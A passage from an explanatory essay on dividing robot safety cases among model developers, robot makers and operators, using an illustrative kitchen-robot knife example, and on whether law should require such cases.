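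The dispute would be easier to judge if Figure had deposited its safety plan with a regulator or an independent auditor. An outsider could then compare the plan before and after the investment and ask why the company had removed each item. Waymo's internal procedure offers some similar protection because its Safety Board approves targets before staff evaluate a release, but it would offer more if outsiders could see the records.

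### Dividing a safety case among several companies

Waymo's safety case covers the whole service, so Waymo can't blame a separate model supplier or taxi operator for a gap in the argument. But a robot may combine one company's model with another's body in a third company's workplace. In *AI robots can go rogue*, Barez (2026) asks whether the blame for an injury would fall on the user who gave the command, the company that built the body or the company that trained the model. Courts have yet to test how existing liability law applies in such cases.

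New European product-liability rules, which apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. Someone injured by a defective robot may therefore have a claim against the supplier of its AI model as well as the robot's manufacturer. Because courts decide liability only after an injury, a safety case still has to establish beforehand which company is responsible for preventing one.

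Industrial robotics already divides the work of making robots safe. In the American R15.08 standards for industrial mobile robots, Part 1 sets requirements for the robot, and Part 3, published in 2026, covers the user's responsibilities at a specific site. ANSI describes the series as a framework covering design, integration and operation. A specialist integrator often decides where to put the robot and what has to happen when a person walks up to it, but nobody automatically has that job in a home.

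Companies can divide a safety case in a similar way if each one states what it guarantees and what it assumes. A model developer might guarantee that its model recognises a child, assuming that the camera has a clear view. To combine the parts, someone has to check every assumption against the other companies' guarantees. An assumption that matches no guarantee needs its own evidence and someone responsible for it.

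The table divides responsibility for part of the knife example, in which the blade must stop before a child comes within 50 centimetres. Here the operator is a company that leases the robot to the household and provides remote help. All figures are illustrative.

| Company | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model sends a stop command within 0.2 seconds of a child coming into clear view | The cameras match those used in testing, and a camera can see the child |
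| Robot maker | The arm stops within 0.1 seconds of receiving the command, and the cameras work as specified | The command arrives in time, and someone keeps the cameras clean |
| Operator | Only approved model versions run, cameras pass a daily check, and remote staff never restart the arm near a child | The robot detects the child without help |

The response times add up to 0.3 seconds, as in the earlier calculation, so the robot has to detect a child running at 2 metres per second while the child is still at least 1.1 metres from the blade. The model developer and the robot maker can both keep their promises in the laboratory, and the operator can follow every procedure.

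The model developer assumes that a camera will have a clear view of the child by the time the child is 1.1 metres away, but nobody has promised this. The robot maker guarantees only that the cameras work, and the operator assumes that the robot can detect children. If the open dishwasher door hides the child, the blade can still be moving when the child reaches it, even if all three companies keep their promises.

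The timing figures have a similar gap, because neither the model developer's nor the robot maker's includes the time a command takes to reach the arm if the model runs on a remote computer. If that adds 0.2 seconds, the child travels another 40 centimetres. This gap is easier to fix than the problem of the hidden child, because engineers can measure the delay and make one of the companies responsible for it.

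The companies also have to divide the permitted failures among themselves. The draft safety case allowed at most one breach in 1,000 knife transfers, or ten in 10,000. The overall failure rate can't exceed the sum of the parts' failure rates, even if the failures are related, so for every 10,000 transfers the companies could allow six failures of recognition, one of stopping, one of operation and two in which no camera sees the child in time.

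To support the stopping claim with 95 per cent confidence, the robot maker would need about 30,000 stops without a failure. An automatic test rig could finish these in about 83 hours, at ten seconds per stop. The visibility claim would need about 15,000 transfers without a failure in kitchens that resemble customers' homes. These would take 500 hours, at two minutes per transfer, and the testing would be much more difficult. No company is responsible for the visibility claim, and because it is also one of the most expensive to support, each company has a reason to leave it to the others.

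The company that sells or leases the finished robot to the family should be responsible for this claim. That company can add a camera, change where the robot stands or stop allowing tasks that involve knives. The model developer doesn't know what the kitchen looks like, and the parents can't be expected to calculate camera angles. If a customer installs a different company's model, someone else needs to take responsibility for the claim before the robot handles a knife again.

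Guarantees about hardware also have to cover every robot sold. Gao Jiyang, founder of the robot maker Galaxea, says that small mechanical differences between units can become larger problems when a foundation model controls them, ECNS reports. A stopping time measured on one carefully adjusted prototype would therefore be weak evidence. Reichwein similarly objects that when a model can move to a new body within hours, the old safety case doesn't move with it. That is true of the safety case as a whole, but some of its evidence does carry over.

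### Whether the law should require a safety case

If the law required every robot company to submit a safety case now, many of the documents would probably be poor. The developer in the knife example couldn't yet justify its target for breaches or show that its test kitchens represented real homes. With a legal deadline approaching, it would be tempted to fill those gaps with reassuring numbers.

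Kolhar describes a common method of hazard analysis in which engineers score a failure from 1 to 10 for severity, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, then multiply the three scores. A catastrophic failure that is rare and easy to detect gets 10 × 1 × 1 = 10, the same total as a trivial failure that is rare but hard to detect (1 × 1 × 10). Officials could easily set a limit on this total, but if they checked nothing else, they would treat the two failures alike.

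Compulsory cases could also favour large companies, because much of the cost is the same however many robots a company sells. DIGITALEUROPE, which lobbied for the change, gives a figure of €600,000 for duplicated assessments, not safety cases. If a safety case cost that much, it would add €6,000 to the cost of each robot for a company that sold 100, and €60 for one that sold 10,000. Large companies could also more easily spare engineers for the committees that write the rules.

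The alternative is to let companies write safety cases voluntarily. Waymo and Aurora both did so before California required one, but they needed to convince officials who could keep their vehicles off public roads. A company can sell a household robot without a permit, and it could lose customers if it published a list of unresolved dangers and its competitors did not publish theirs. Barez expects market pressure to keep favouring rapid deployment over cautious engineering until regulators assign liability explicitly.

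Voluntary safety cases are more likely to work in workplaces than in homes. A warehouse operator has injury records, legal duties to its staff and enough buying power to insist on seeing the evidence. A family has none of these, and its young children haven't agreed to take part in a trial. There is therefore most reason to make safety cases compulsory for home robots, which also have the weakest standards.

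The law could require a company to submit only the parts of a safety case that it can already produce: the list of permitted tasks, the results of its stopping tests, the name of the company responsible for each claim, and a list of the claims that still lack evidence. For the kitchen robot, the stopping tests and the 3,000 laboratory knife transfers would take fewer than 200 hours of robot time, which even a small company could manage. The regulator could then approve the robot for plates and cups, and withhold approval for knives until a company had taken responsibility for showing that the cameras would see a child in time.
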